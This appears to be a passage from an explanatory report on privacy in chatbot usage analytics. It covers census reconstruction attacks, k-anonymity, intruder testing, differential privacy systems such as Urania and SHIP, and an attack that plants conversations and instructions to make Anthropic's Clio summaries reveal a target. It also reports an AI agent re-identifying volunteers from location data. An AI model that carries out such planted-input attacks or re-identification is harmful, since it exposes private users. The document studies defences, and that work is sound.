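When the researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged that this class of attack posed a risk. It said it was exploring better filters at both summarising steps and tighter limits on access to Clio. After an outside audit found a different problem, it has since announced plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This should also make the attack harder, because an attacker would need more accounts. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

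They also argue that a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one. Anthropic's hired auditors worked from finished clusters, so they could not have planted conversations. A stronger test makes sense because planting conversations will probably get easier as AI agents improve. Anthropic could run one on its own system with invented targets, real traffic and realistic sampling, which would answer the main question left open by tests on the laboratory copy.

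In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted called Cliopatra a clever new take on an old attack, since experts have known for decades that attackers can defeat k-anonymity by adding their own records. Ted criticised Anthropic for calling Clio privacy-preserving without saying what kind of attacker it should withstand. The August threat model partly addresses this criticism. Ted also thought that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because of sampling and partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. The second reason no longer holds, because Anthropic published the pilot's clusters in August.

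Published descriptions have one advantage over published transcripts. An attacker has to plant conversations before the developer takes its sample, so nobody can use a better model to repeat this attack on an old release. But attackers can try again with each new study.

### Would fixed categories be safer?

Annamalai and colleagues think that systems at other companies have similar weaknesses, but they did not test those systems. The one Microsoft uses to study health conversations is the closest to Clio, and it also relies on model-written summaries and clusters.

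OpenAI's system instead has models label each conversation from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 options, after software removes identifying details. OpenAI publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves little room for an unexpected private detail to appear in the results. The fixed lists also mean that OpenAI can find only the kinds of use it has already listed, whereas Anthropic designed Clio to find uses that nobody had anticipated.

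Fixed labels still leave some risk. An attacker could plant conversations to push a total over the minimum, and a rare combination of labels might single somebody out even if each label is common.

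## What have statistical agencies learned about publishing data safely?

Once a developer has turned conversations into counts, it has much the same problem as a census office. Statistical agencies have spent decades developing methods, called *statistical disclosure control*, for publishing detailed tables about a population without exposing anyone in it. Many of these methods would work on a chatbot company's tables, but they can fail. The US Census Bureau discovered that it could reconstruct individual records from tables it had considered safe.

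### Protecting small numbers

Suppose a developer counts the conversations from one county by the user's occupation and topic:

| Occupation | Health | Money | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vets | 1 | 8 | 21 | 30 |
| Teachers | 12 | 14 | 44 | 70 |
| Nurses | 17 | 9 | 54 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | 119 | 180 |

The 1 in the top row describes a single conversation, and a colleague might guess whose it was. Agencies usually set a minimum count and withhold, or *suppress*, anything smaller. If the minimum is five, the developer removes the 1, but a reader can recover it by subtracting 8 and 21 from the row total of 30. The developer therefore has to hide three other numbers too, though they are harmless in themselves. Hiding the 8 and the 12 prevents subtraction along the row and down the column, but a reader could work out both of those numbers unless the developer also hides the 14.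 With all four hidden, a reader can tell only that the first hidden number is somewhere from 0 to 9.

Anthropic's threat model includes a similar case. Claude might rate the user's frustration as low in 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations and medium in 29%. Even if Clio suppresses the "high" category as too small, a reader can subtract to find that it contained one conversation. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it leads to one, such as exposing a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. That seems reasonable for frustration, because the number doesn't show whose conversation it was. It would be harder to defend if the category were suicidal thoughts and people could guess who was in the cluster. Anthropic could easily fix the problem by reporting a combined 30% as "medium or high".

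Rounding is simpler than suppression. If the developer rounds every number in the table to the nearest five, the 1 becomes 0, and a reader knows only that the true number is 0, 1 or 2. Subtraction also no longer recovers the original number. The rounded health column shows 0, 10 and 15 with a total of 30, so a reader who subtracts 10 and 15 from the total gets 5.

An agency can also alter the records before making tables. It can *swap* an unusual household with a similar one in another area, so a count of one may refer to someone who lives elsewhere. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) swapped between 7% and 10% of households in the 2021 census of England and Wales.

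ONS also lets people build their own tables online, so someone could request two nearly identical tables and subtract one from the other. To guard against this, ONS changes about 14% of the counts in a typical table by a small amount. Each person's record has a fixed random number, and the sum of these numbers for everyone in a cell determines the change to its count. The same group of people always gets the same change, so nobody can average it away by requesting the table repeatedly.

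### When everyone in a group has the same secret

Agencies and companies sometimes release individual records instead of counts. Latanya Sweeney, who found Governor Weld's medical records, helped to develop k-anonymity as a standard for this. These six invented records meet it for k = 3, because each has the same occupation, area and age as at least two others:

| Occupation | Area | Age | Asked about |
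|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | North coast | 40–49 | Debt |
| Vet | North coast | 40–49 | Debt |
| Vet | North coast | 40–49 | Debt |
| Teacher | North coast | 40–49 | Debt |
| Teacher | North coast | 40–49 | Divorce |
| Teacher | North coast | 40–49 | Finding a job |

The vets in the first three records all asked about debt, so anyone who knows that a particular vet is in the data learns that she did too, even without knowing which record is hers. Raising k helps only if the sensitive values in the larger group are more varied. Some later standards therefore require several different sensitive values in each group, though a reader still learns something if nearly everyone in the group has the same one.

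According to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK privacy regulator, the National Health Service sets k at five for strong anonymisation of published health data. The ICO also warns that k-anonymity works poorly for data with many variables. Each extra variable divides the groups further, so the publisher has to blur or delete more data to keep them large enough. Such treatment would have made the Netflix ratings nearly useless, because almost every subscriber was unique.

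### Rebuilding a dataset from its totals

All of these methods are meant to make a particular table or file safe. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that many answers about a dataset, each harmless alone, can together reveal almost all of the data.

They imagined a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each person and tells an attacker roughly how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the counts were exact, the attacker could ask about a group, ask again without one member, and subtract to learn that person's answer. Small errors prevent this, but the attacker can ask about many random, overlapping groups and then look for a set of yeses and noes for everyone that fits all the counts, allowing for the errors. A set that is wrong about many people will almost certainly contradict at least one count, so a set that fits them all is almost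 certainly nearly right.

Dinur and Nissim proved that this attack works whenever the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three would give hardly any protection. The number of questions the attacker needs grows only a little faster than the number of people. A publisher therefore has to limit how many questions it answers or make the answers considerably less accurate.

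In practice, data publishers rarely let outsiders request statistics on any group they choose. *Anonymization*, a review of research in this area, notes that later researchers extended the attack to ordinary tables and some regression results, but assumed that the attacker already knew everything about each person except one sensitive fact. The review identifies only one successful attack of this kind on real published tables, which the US Census Bureau carried out on itself.

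### The attack on the 2010 Census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census, after swapping some households' records between locations to protect privacy. Many of the statistics described single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The Bureau had much stricter rules for individual records, which it released only as a 10% sample and only for areas of at least 100,000 people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an attacker could use the published statistics to get around those rules.

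In a block with one resident, the attack needs no special software. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table gives the resident's race, another gives his sex and age group, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, these make up his record. For larger blocks, the researchers turned each published count into an equation and used a computer to find a set of people consistent with all the equations. By calculating how much any two solutions could differ, they found that only one was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this without confidential data. The rebuilt records matched the Bureau's file exactly on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but the Bureau had already swapped households in that file.

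The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to a commercial database of names and addresses. This linked each matched person's name to a race and ethnicity. They repeated the match with accurate ages and addresses from the census to simulate a better-informed attacker.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already objected to an earlier version of the results. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but had not said how many would match by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would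 be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

Abowd and colleagues later compared their attack with simple guessing, and the results partly support the critics:

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | People unlike their neighbours, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
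| Guessing the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The percentages are precision, the share of the attack's answers that were right. Across the whole population, the attack did about as well as guessing. The last column covers people in the exactly rebuilt blocks who were the only person of their sex and age group in their block, and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. The attack produced answers for 2.4 million of these 3.4 million people, and 95.2% of those answers were right. It produced no answer for the other 1 million, many of whom had been hidden by swapping. The Bureau used confidential responses to select this group. A real attacker would have only the rebuilt records, where swapping makes some people wrongly appear to differ from their neighbours, so the attacker's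 precision would probably be lower.

Guessing fails for these people because the only evidence of their race in the tables is their own response. Abowd and colleagues argue that an agency should ask whether a reader could have learned the same fact if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people are White, so anyone can confidently guess a resident's race without learning anything about that resident's census form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* unintentionally illustrates this by inferring race and ethnicity more precisely from data with the newer 2020 protections than the Bureau's attack did from the 2010 tables. This doesn't show a leak by the Bureau's standard, because precise guesses can come from general patterns.

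The critics were therefore right that the overall match rate was uninformative, but the attack did expose a minority of people. It is less clear how much harm this could do. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that other census tables cover adopted children and same-sex couples, though they did not try to rebuild those details. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's responses. That is reassuring, but cases could go undocumented because someone who did this for private reasons would be unlikely to announce it.

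Even when the researchers swapped half of all homes, the attack was correct for 78% of the vulnerable people for whom it gave an answer. The Bureau decided to add mathematically controlled noise to the 2020 Census instead.

### Giving fewer people more detail

Some research needs data too detailed to publish safely. Agencies often let selected researchers work with such data under supervision, using a checklist called the *Five Safes* that ONS developed in the early 2000s.

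| Element | What the agency asks |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? |
| Safe settings | Does the place or computer system prevent misuse? |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify people from the records? |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone after they leave? |

An agency can relax one element if the others are strong enough. In a secure research centre, approved researchers analyse detailed records with names removed, either in a supervised room or through a remote connection that stops them from copying anything out. Staff check every result before release for small counts, maximum values (which may describe one person), and results that someone could subtract from earlier ones. The Census Bureau applied similar checks to the study of its own weaknesses, and the researchers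 had to round most counts from confidential files to four significant digits.

When Anthropic put 1,250 interview transcripts on a public website, it gave up control over who used them, for what purpose and in what setting, and over what those users published, so any protection had to come from the content of the transcripts themselves. Secure centres keep these controls, but they are slow and expensive, and they exclude people who cannot get approval, including some of an institution's critics.

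### Asking people to attack the data

Agencies can also protect data too heavily. The UK Department of Health once withheld abortion counts below ten, and the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, challenged this in court. In 2011 the High Court ruled that the detailed figures were not personal data. A central reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could use them to identify a patient. The following year, partly because of this case, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommended the motivated intruder test.

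The ICO expects this intruder to use the internet, libraries and public records, and to question people who might know something, but it does not count a lucky guess as identification. The intruder may be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, so an organisation has to consider what people close to the target already know.

*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test that ONS ran before publishing its tables. Because the data was still secret, all 18 intruders were ONS staff or contractors. Each had about three and a half hours with tables for an area they had chosen, a second laptop with internet access, and up to £50 for paid search sites. They claimed more than 50 times to have found someone, and staff checked these claims against the original census forms.

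Just under half of the claims were correct. ONS had required most claims to be wrong, so the tables narrowly passed. Intruders were right 67% of the time when they were fairly sure but only 47% when they were very sure, so their confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy. Claims about themselves or their family were correct 61% of the time, and claims about neighbours 36%. Some intruders who thought they had found themselves were wrong. Only one claim concerned a person the intruder did not know, and it was wrong. The intruders found plenty of information online but struggled to connect it to a small count in a table.

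### An intruder with an AI model

AI agents are good at connecting scattered facts. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested this with 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They simulated three weeks of phone location data around each person's real home and, where applicable, workplace. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 located both places, checked a public register to see what kind of building the home was, and searched directories and employers' websites for a name. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. In a 2007 study, a researcher used a simple program and an online phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers from their location data.

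The Swiss researchers had searched by hand and judged that only 25 of the 43 people could be named. The agent found 72% of those 25, and its main advantage over a careful human was cost. The £50 that ONS offered each intruder would pay for more than 20 of the agent's searches, and an attacker can run many at once, so an agency can no longer assume that an intruder will concentrate on one or two people.

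The official standards already take this into account. The ICO lists AI chatbots among an intruder's likely sources, and says that organisations should take a method more seriously as it becomes cheaper and more practical. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EU's data protection authorities, cites a court case about a press release. The court had to consider what investigative journalists could discover, because the release was meant for them. AI agents give many other people some of the same research skills. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft also warns against relying on an organisation's lack of motivation to identify people, because motivation is hard to prove and can change.

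The most realistic threat to the vet is probably a neighbour who can now use an agent, because the agent alone still lacks what the neighbour knows. Agencies can also use agents to run intruder tests. ONS needed months of planning and security-cleared volunteers for its test, whereas an automated one could be run on every release.

### Which lessons apply to conversations?

When Clio answers a multiple-choice question about every conversation, the result is an ordinary table, and the agencies' rules apply almost unchanged. ONS refuses to produce a table unless at least 20 people fall outside the most common category, which reduces the risk of revealing a secret that a group shares. ONS also limits how many variables a user can combine. A developer could automate both rules.

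The census attack also shows that a developer should judge all its tables about the same people together. Anthropic argues that combining its studies would not help an attacker much, because each uses a new random sample from a different period. This is a good argument about separate studies, but a single study may still produce many tables about the same conversations. Sampling also gives developers an advantage over a census, because someone who finds a chatbot statistic that fits the vet cannot be sure that her conversation was in the sample. Almost everyone is in a census, so a person who is unique in a table is usually unique in the block.

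Free text is much harder to protect. The Census Bureau could calculate that 44% of people were the only person of their age and sex in their block, because it knew which columns an attacker would use. A transcript has no fixed list of variables, and any remark in it may identify someone. The ICO says that methods for statistical data generally don't suit interview transcripts, which can require careful human judgement. Asking fixed questions and keeping only the answers avoids this problem, but Clio's written descriptions partly reintroduce it.

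Those descriptions also come from a model. When ONS changes a count, it knows how large the change can be and how often it happens, but nobody sets the probability that Claude will misdescribe a cluster or include a revealing detail. Claude's mistakes may mislead researchers without reliably confusing an intruder. The Census Bureau's test of what a reader could have learned without a particular person's data is also difficult to apply, because Clio's clusters change from one run to the next even when nobody's data is removed.

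Intruder testing transfers best to usage data, because it works on any kind of release and does not require a list of variables. Anthropic has commissioned one test of this kind on Clio's clusters. Developers can check the intruders' claims, as ONS did, because they know which account each conversation came from. However, checking a claim means linking a named person to a private conversation, so a developer would need to restrict the work to a few vetted staff and delete the results afterwards.

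## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after reconstructing its own 2010 records, and Google has applied it to chatbot conversations. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence the published results. That limit holds however much an attacker knows and whatever models the attacker uses, a guarantee that no redaction method or minimum cluster size can provide. However, the publisher must deliberately make its results less accurate, and results for small groups lose the most accuracy.

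### The definition

Suppose a developer could run an analysis twice, once with the vet's conversation in the data and once without it. Differential privacy requires the analysis to include some randomness, and it requires every possible result to be nearly as likely in one run as in the other. Someone who reads the result then has little basis for telling which run produced it. Liu and colleagues, who developed Google's system Urania, call an analysis M (ε, δ)-differentially private if

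Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of results E.

The first number, ε (epsilon), is the *privacy budget*. If both numbers are zero, the results cannot depend on anyone's data, so they are useless. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.7, and adding the vet's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions. It needs to be well below one divided by the number of users. With a million users and a δ of one in a million, a system could give each user's conversation a one-in-a-million chance of being published in full and still meet the definition, although it would expose one person on average.

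The budget limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose a study covers only conversations about Parkinson's medicines, and a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the vet's conversation is in it. If δ is zero, the published results can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the multiplier is about 2.7, and the neighbour's estimate can rise to about 2.7%. At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, and the estimate can rise to about 97%. The study would count as "differentially private" in both cases, so the term means little unless the publisher also gives the budget.

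These figures are upper limits, and most attackers would learn much less. But the limit is higher for a neighbour who already knows that her conversation is in the data and wants to know which of two illnesses it mentions. Under this definition, swapping one version of a conversation for another counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so at ε = 1 a 1% suspicion can rise to as much as 6.9%.

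Nothing anyone later does with the published results can weaken the guarantee, so an old release, unlike a rewritten transcript, does not become less safe as models improve.

### Why noise works where a fixed minimum fails

The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise to counts. With Urania's noise at ε = 1, a published count is within one of the true count about 80% of the time. Noise that small makes no practical difference to a count of 12,000, but it prevents a reader from reliably telling a count of one from a count of zero.

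Groups that a system discovers in the data need more protection, because the mere appearance of a group called "vets asking about levodopa" shows that someone is in it. The system therefore adds noise to each group's size and publishes the group only if the noisy size is above a threshold. If each user can belong to only one group, a standard threshold, which Liu and colleagues also use for choosing keywords, is

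τ = (1/ε) × ln[(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)], rounded up.

With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, this comes to 14. The chance that a group appears then depends on its size:

| Users in the group | Chance that the group appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than one in a million |
| 8 | 0.07% |
| 11 | 1.3% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 17 | 96% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

A group of 8 would appear about once in 1,500 attempts. Reducing δ to one in a trillion raises the threshold only to 27.

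Many publishers already withhold groups larger than this, but the noisy threshold gives better protection when an attacker plants conversations. Suppose the attacker opens 13 accounts and has each send a conversation like the vet's. With a fixed minimum of 14, the group appears if and only if the vet is in the data, so the attacker learns with certainty whether she is. With the noisy threshold, the group appears 27% of the time if she is in the data and 10% of the time if she isn't. An attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance she was in the data would raise that to 2.7% after seeing the group appear, which is exactly the limit.

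### Repeated studies and repeated users

Privacy losses add up. If a developer runs two studies on the same conversations, with budgets of ε₁ and ε₂, the combined budget is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs add in the same way. Twelve monthly studies of the same data at ε = 1 could raise a 1% suspicion to 99.9%. More careful accounting often gives a lower total, but a developer that keeps publishing must eventually accept weaker protection or stop using the old data. Outside researchers would draw on the same budget as the company's own analysts, so someone would have to decide whose questions should take priority.

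Privacy losses don't add up across studies that use separate sets of conversations, because each conversation affects only one result. A developer could use January's conversations for one study and February's for the next. This protects a single conversation well, but someone who uses the chatbot every month is in every study, so that person's privacy losses still add up.

Protecting a user is harder than protecting a conversation because one person may have many conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study how people generate images with Gemini. The total privacy budget was very small, with ε at most 0.04 and δ = 0, but it applied to a single conversation. For someone with 25 such conversations during the study period, the limit is equivalent to ε = 1, and for someone with 200 it is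 equivalent to ε = 8. The researchers could not say how many people this affected because their data did not show which conversations came from the same user.

To protect all of a user's conversations together, a developer has to link them, limit how much each user can contribute, and add noise in proportion to that limit. In the earlier example, letting each user belong to five groups instead of one raises the threshold from 14 to 66, and allowing ten raises it to 132. A low limit reduces the noise but undercounts what heavy users do.

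Even choosing the limit can expose someone. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who surrounds one person's data with planted records, so that a limit calculated from the data depends on whether that person belongs to an "embarrassing" group. The paper's system, which Google uses to analyze data from people's devices, therefore uses differential privacy to choose its limits too. It also caps how many times each upload can contribute to a result. But its guarantee covers only one upload. In 2025 the team planned to extend it to everything a user sends over a period such as a week.

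### Urania

Clio's descriptions are hard to protect with noise because a model writes them after reading about real conversations. Urania, which Google researchers published in June 2025, gets around this by having the model write from a short list of protected keywords. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summary into an embedding. Nobody outside the system sees either, so this step needs no noise.
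2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and keeps the assignments secret.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those below a threshold.
4. A model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, and for each one picks up to five words from a list of about 200. The system counts the picks, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words.
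5. Another model writes a title and description from those words alone.

The list of keywords must not reveal anything either, so Liu and colleagues tried taking it from public conversations, from private ones with added noise, and from a mixture. The model that writes the description never reads a conversation. An attacker can still plant instructions in conversations, but each planted conversation can do little more than shift the clusters slightly and add a few votes for words already on the list.

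The researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio, since Anthropic has not published Clio's code. They ran both on conversations from the public LMSYS-1M-Chat collection and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Each budget below is the total for all of Urania's steps, including choosing keywords. The second column ignores δ.

| Total ε | Highest a 1% suspicion could rise | Topics found | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
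|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 7.8% | 64% |
| 8 | 97% | 27.1% | 69% |
| 14 | 99.99% | 46.1% | 65% |
| 17 | Over 99.99% | 72.3% | 62% |
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues label the first row "high privacy", but its formal guarantee is weak, and even at that setting Urania lost most of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering step, which placed many cluster centres where there were few or no conversations. Better clustering could recover some of the loss.

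The last column is less encouraging than it looks, because the language model used as a judge gave both systems an average below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored their summaries separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-style system filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An analyst would learn almost nothing from Urania's title. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to this loss of detail than the model was.

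The Urania paper also tests a simple attack, which uses the published summaries to guess whether a set of 100 synthetic conversations included a sensitive medical one. Half the sets did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Urania's privacy budget in this test was 21, which makes the formal guarantee almost meaningless.

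The planted-conversation attack by Annamalai and colleagues was a harder test. Urania at ε = 25 reduced the attack's precision from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model, but at ε = 50 precision was back to 100% with one of the four models. Noise can evidently hinder a real attack even when ε is so large that the formal guarantee is very weak.

Google's image study shows that a much stricter budget can work with enough data. From 2.1 million conversations, Tucker-Ray and colleagues still obtained about 800 clusters, on subjects as specific as restaurant menus and floor plans. They found, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters asked for people in the image. However, the noise prevented them from precisely comparing how users in different categories worded their requests. They also could not check the model's classifications against real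 conversations, and they advise readers to treat the results as directions and rough rankings. Some of their country rankings depend on differences of a tenth of a percentage point, which are probably not meaningful.

### SHIP

Urania puts each conversation into one cluster, so it cannot easily show how two things are related, such as which kinds of user ask for which kinds of help. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that produces a table instead. Analysts write down the questions they want to answer, then a model works out which columns the table needs, such as the user's intent and the topic of the conversation.

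SHIP then creates up to three levels of categories for each column. A model reads the conversations and proposes categories, and the system keeps those that pass a noisy threshold. Because this misses less common categories, a second model suggests more from general knowledge. The system then measures noisy counts for selected combinations of categories and generates an artificial table that roughly matches them. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

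Chen and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could answer 300 factual questions using only what each system released. They used WildChat and a set of synthetic conversations with known answers. The closest competitor was usually a simpler method that finds one level of categories and counts each column separately.

| Conversations | Total ε | Urania | Simpler method | SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
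| WildChat | 1 | 6.0% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| WildChat | 5 | 7.3% | 46.3% | 53.3% |
| WildChat | 10 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 71.3% |
| Synthetic | 5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 72.0% |
| Synthetic | 10 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 67.0% |

SHIP is clearly better for this purpose, though the comparison favours it. The researchers designed it to answer questions like these, whereas Urania is for exploring data without knowing what to ask, and the reference answers came from three-level categories like SHIP's. Surprisingly, a larger privacy budget did not make SHIP more accurate, which suggests that noise was not its main source of error. Chen and colleagues did not include a version without noise in this test, so it is hard to say how much privacy protection reduced accuracy.

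Sampling also helps explain why SHIP does well at a low privacy budget. For WildChat, the researchers analysed a random 2% of conversations. Since an attacker cannot know whether the target was sampled, an overall ε of 1 allows a budget of about 4.5 within the sample. Google's image study also used a random sample, which presumably helped it reach an ε of 0.04.

SHIP still loses unusual combinations, even when each part is common. Chen and colleagues used it to record the order in which people changed subject. It handled a conversation that went from chemistry to law to history. For another that went from programming to finance, chemistry, litigation and history, it recorded only "programming", because too few people had covered the same subjects in that order.

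### The 2020 US Census

The 2020 US Census has been the largest public trial of differential privacy. In June 2021 the Census Bureau set the budget for its redistricting data, the counts that states use to draw electoral districts, at ε = 19.61. It allotted 17.14 of this to data about people and 2.47 to data about housing, with a δ of one in ten billion. The Bureau published state population totals without noise.

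If an attacker could use the whole privacy budget for people against one person, a 1% suspicion could rise to more than 99.99%. But the Bureau spread the budget across many tables, at levels from the nation down to the census block, so the results probably reveal much less about any single fact. Critics could still reasonably ask how much protection the formal guarantee gave at that budget.

Most objections were that the noise was too great. An error of five people is negligible in a city of 50,000 but is an eighth of the population of a hamlet of 40. While tuning the system, the Bureau aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time in areas of 500 people or more. Smaller areas had no such target, and some blocks in the published data had children but no adults. The Bureau also adjusted the noisy counts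 to remove negative numbers and make the totals agree. Researchers objected that this tended to raise the smallest counts and lower larger ones.

Alabama sued, arguing that the Bureau would give it false numbers for drawing districts, but in June 2021 a federal court declined to block the method. The Bureau replied to such criticism that errors in individual blocks mostly cancel out when users combine blocks into larger areas, which it advised them to do. It also pointed out that every census contains other errors, such as missing people or counting them twice. The older method of swapping households also distorted the data for small areas, and the Bureau had kept the swapping rate secret, so users could not allow for the distortion. With differential privacy, it could publish the method and the amount of noise.

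The objectors largely won in June 2026, when a Trump administration order banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect privacy, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026). The agencies still need to protect people's privacy, so they may have to withhold more data. *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, from Talking Points Memo, reported that Census officials have conceded the rule will make it impossible to publish some data. The Center for Children and Families (2026), a Georgetown University research centre, warned in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* that health policy researchers could lose detail they rely on. Figures for small communities that used to be published with noise may therefore not be published at all.

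### When the rare cases matter most

A team looking for misuse may care more about eight people asking how to make a nerve agent than about eight million asking for recipes. Those eight people would almost never appear as a group at the privacy budget in the earlier example. Doubling ε to 2 would lower the threshold to 7, and the group would appear 88% of the time, but everyone else in the data would have weaker protection.

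If a group can appear only when someone is in it, differential privacy limits the chance of publishing a group of one to δ, however large the privacy budget ε. A system that reliably reports a lone user planning an attack therefore cannot be differentially private. The same limit protects the vet, because it applies to any group of one, whether that person has a secret or poses a threat.

Urania's results suggest that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. From its loosest privacy setting to the next loosest, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but the share of topics it found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues think the clustering may be systematically excluding some kinds of conversation, though their tests could not show which.

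One reply is that a developer can catch dangerous users through a separate process for rare events, and should not use published statistics for this. In that process, classifiers would flag individual conversations and a few authorised staff would investigate them under strict rules. Anthropic already keeps Clio's safety searches partly separate from its research.

This resolves the objection for the company's own safety team, but outsiders still get only the noisy results. A regulator or researcher may want to know whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice to a handful of people in crisis, and the developer has a stake in the answer. For oversight to work, someone independent would also need access to the separate process, or at least the power to audit it.

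A developer can add noise and still publish a useful estimate of how often serious events occur. Suppose its classifiers flag 40 users for seeking help with weapons. If each user counts once, noise at ε = 1 would leave the published count between 37 and 43 about 97% of the time. That is accurate enough to show whether the problem is growing, but the count does not show what the users asked or how the chatbot replied.

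### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups, such as the racial make-up of a county. If a study finds that most vets who use a chatbot check doses with it, the vet's clients may conclude that she does too, whether or not her conversations were in the data. The protection also weakens for small groups whose members are all in the data. If ε is 1 for each person, it is 3 for all three vets in her town together and 15 for a business of 15 people.

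The guarantee covers only the results the developer releases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce the risks of collecting conversations in one place or letting another company's model process them. Theft and court orders also remain a threat as long as the developer keeps the raw text.

Outsiders also have to trust that the developer added the noise correctly and tracked the privacy budget honestly, unless the developer uses a system like Cheu and colleagues', which relies on secure hardware to let outsiders verify this.

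Differential privacy also does not guarantee that a result is true. If noise pushes an empty cluster over Urania's threshold, the system gives it random keywords, and a model writes a plausible description of conversations that never took place. This protects people, because a reader cannot be sure that any particular small cluster is real, but for the same reason researchers should be cautious about basing an argument on one.

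## What do research ethics rules and privacy law ask of a developer?

A developer can choose whether to add noise to its statistics or rewrite its transcripts, unless an outside rule requires it. University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before they study people, but US law seldom requires this of an AI company that pays for its own research. Privacy law does apply to companies, especially in Europe, where regulators in two countries have rejected one firm's claim that its health records were anonymous. Both kinds of rule depend on how easily someone could identify a person from the data, so their requirements change as re-identification becomes easier.

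### When does a study need ethics review?

An *institutional review board* (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it starts. It weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits, checks what the researchers will tell participants, and can demand changes or refuse approval. US federal agencies share a set of regulations for these reviews, called the Common Rule.

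The Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?*, which uses wording shared across the agencies, limits the rule to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that studies its own users with its own money normally falls outside that scope. But a federal grant would bring a study under the rule, the Food and Drug Administration has similar requirements for medical products, and Maryland extends the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state. Many universities also review their staff's research regardless of who funds it, so a company may encounter an IRB through an academic partner.

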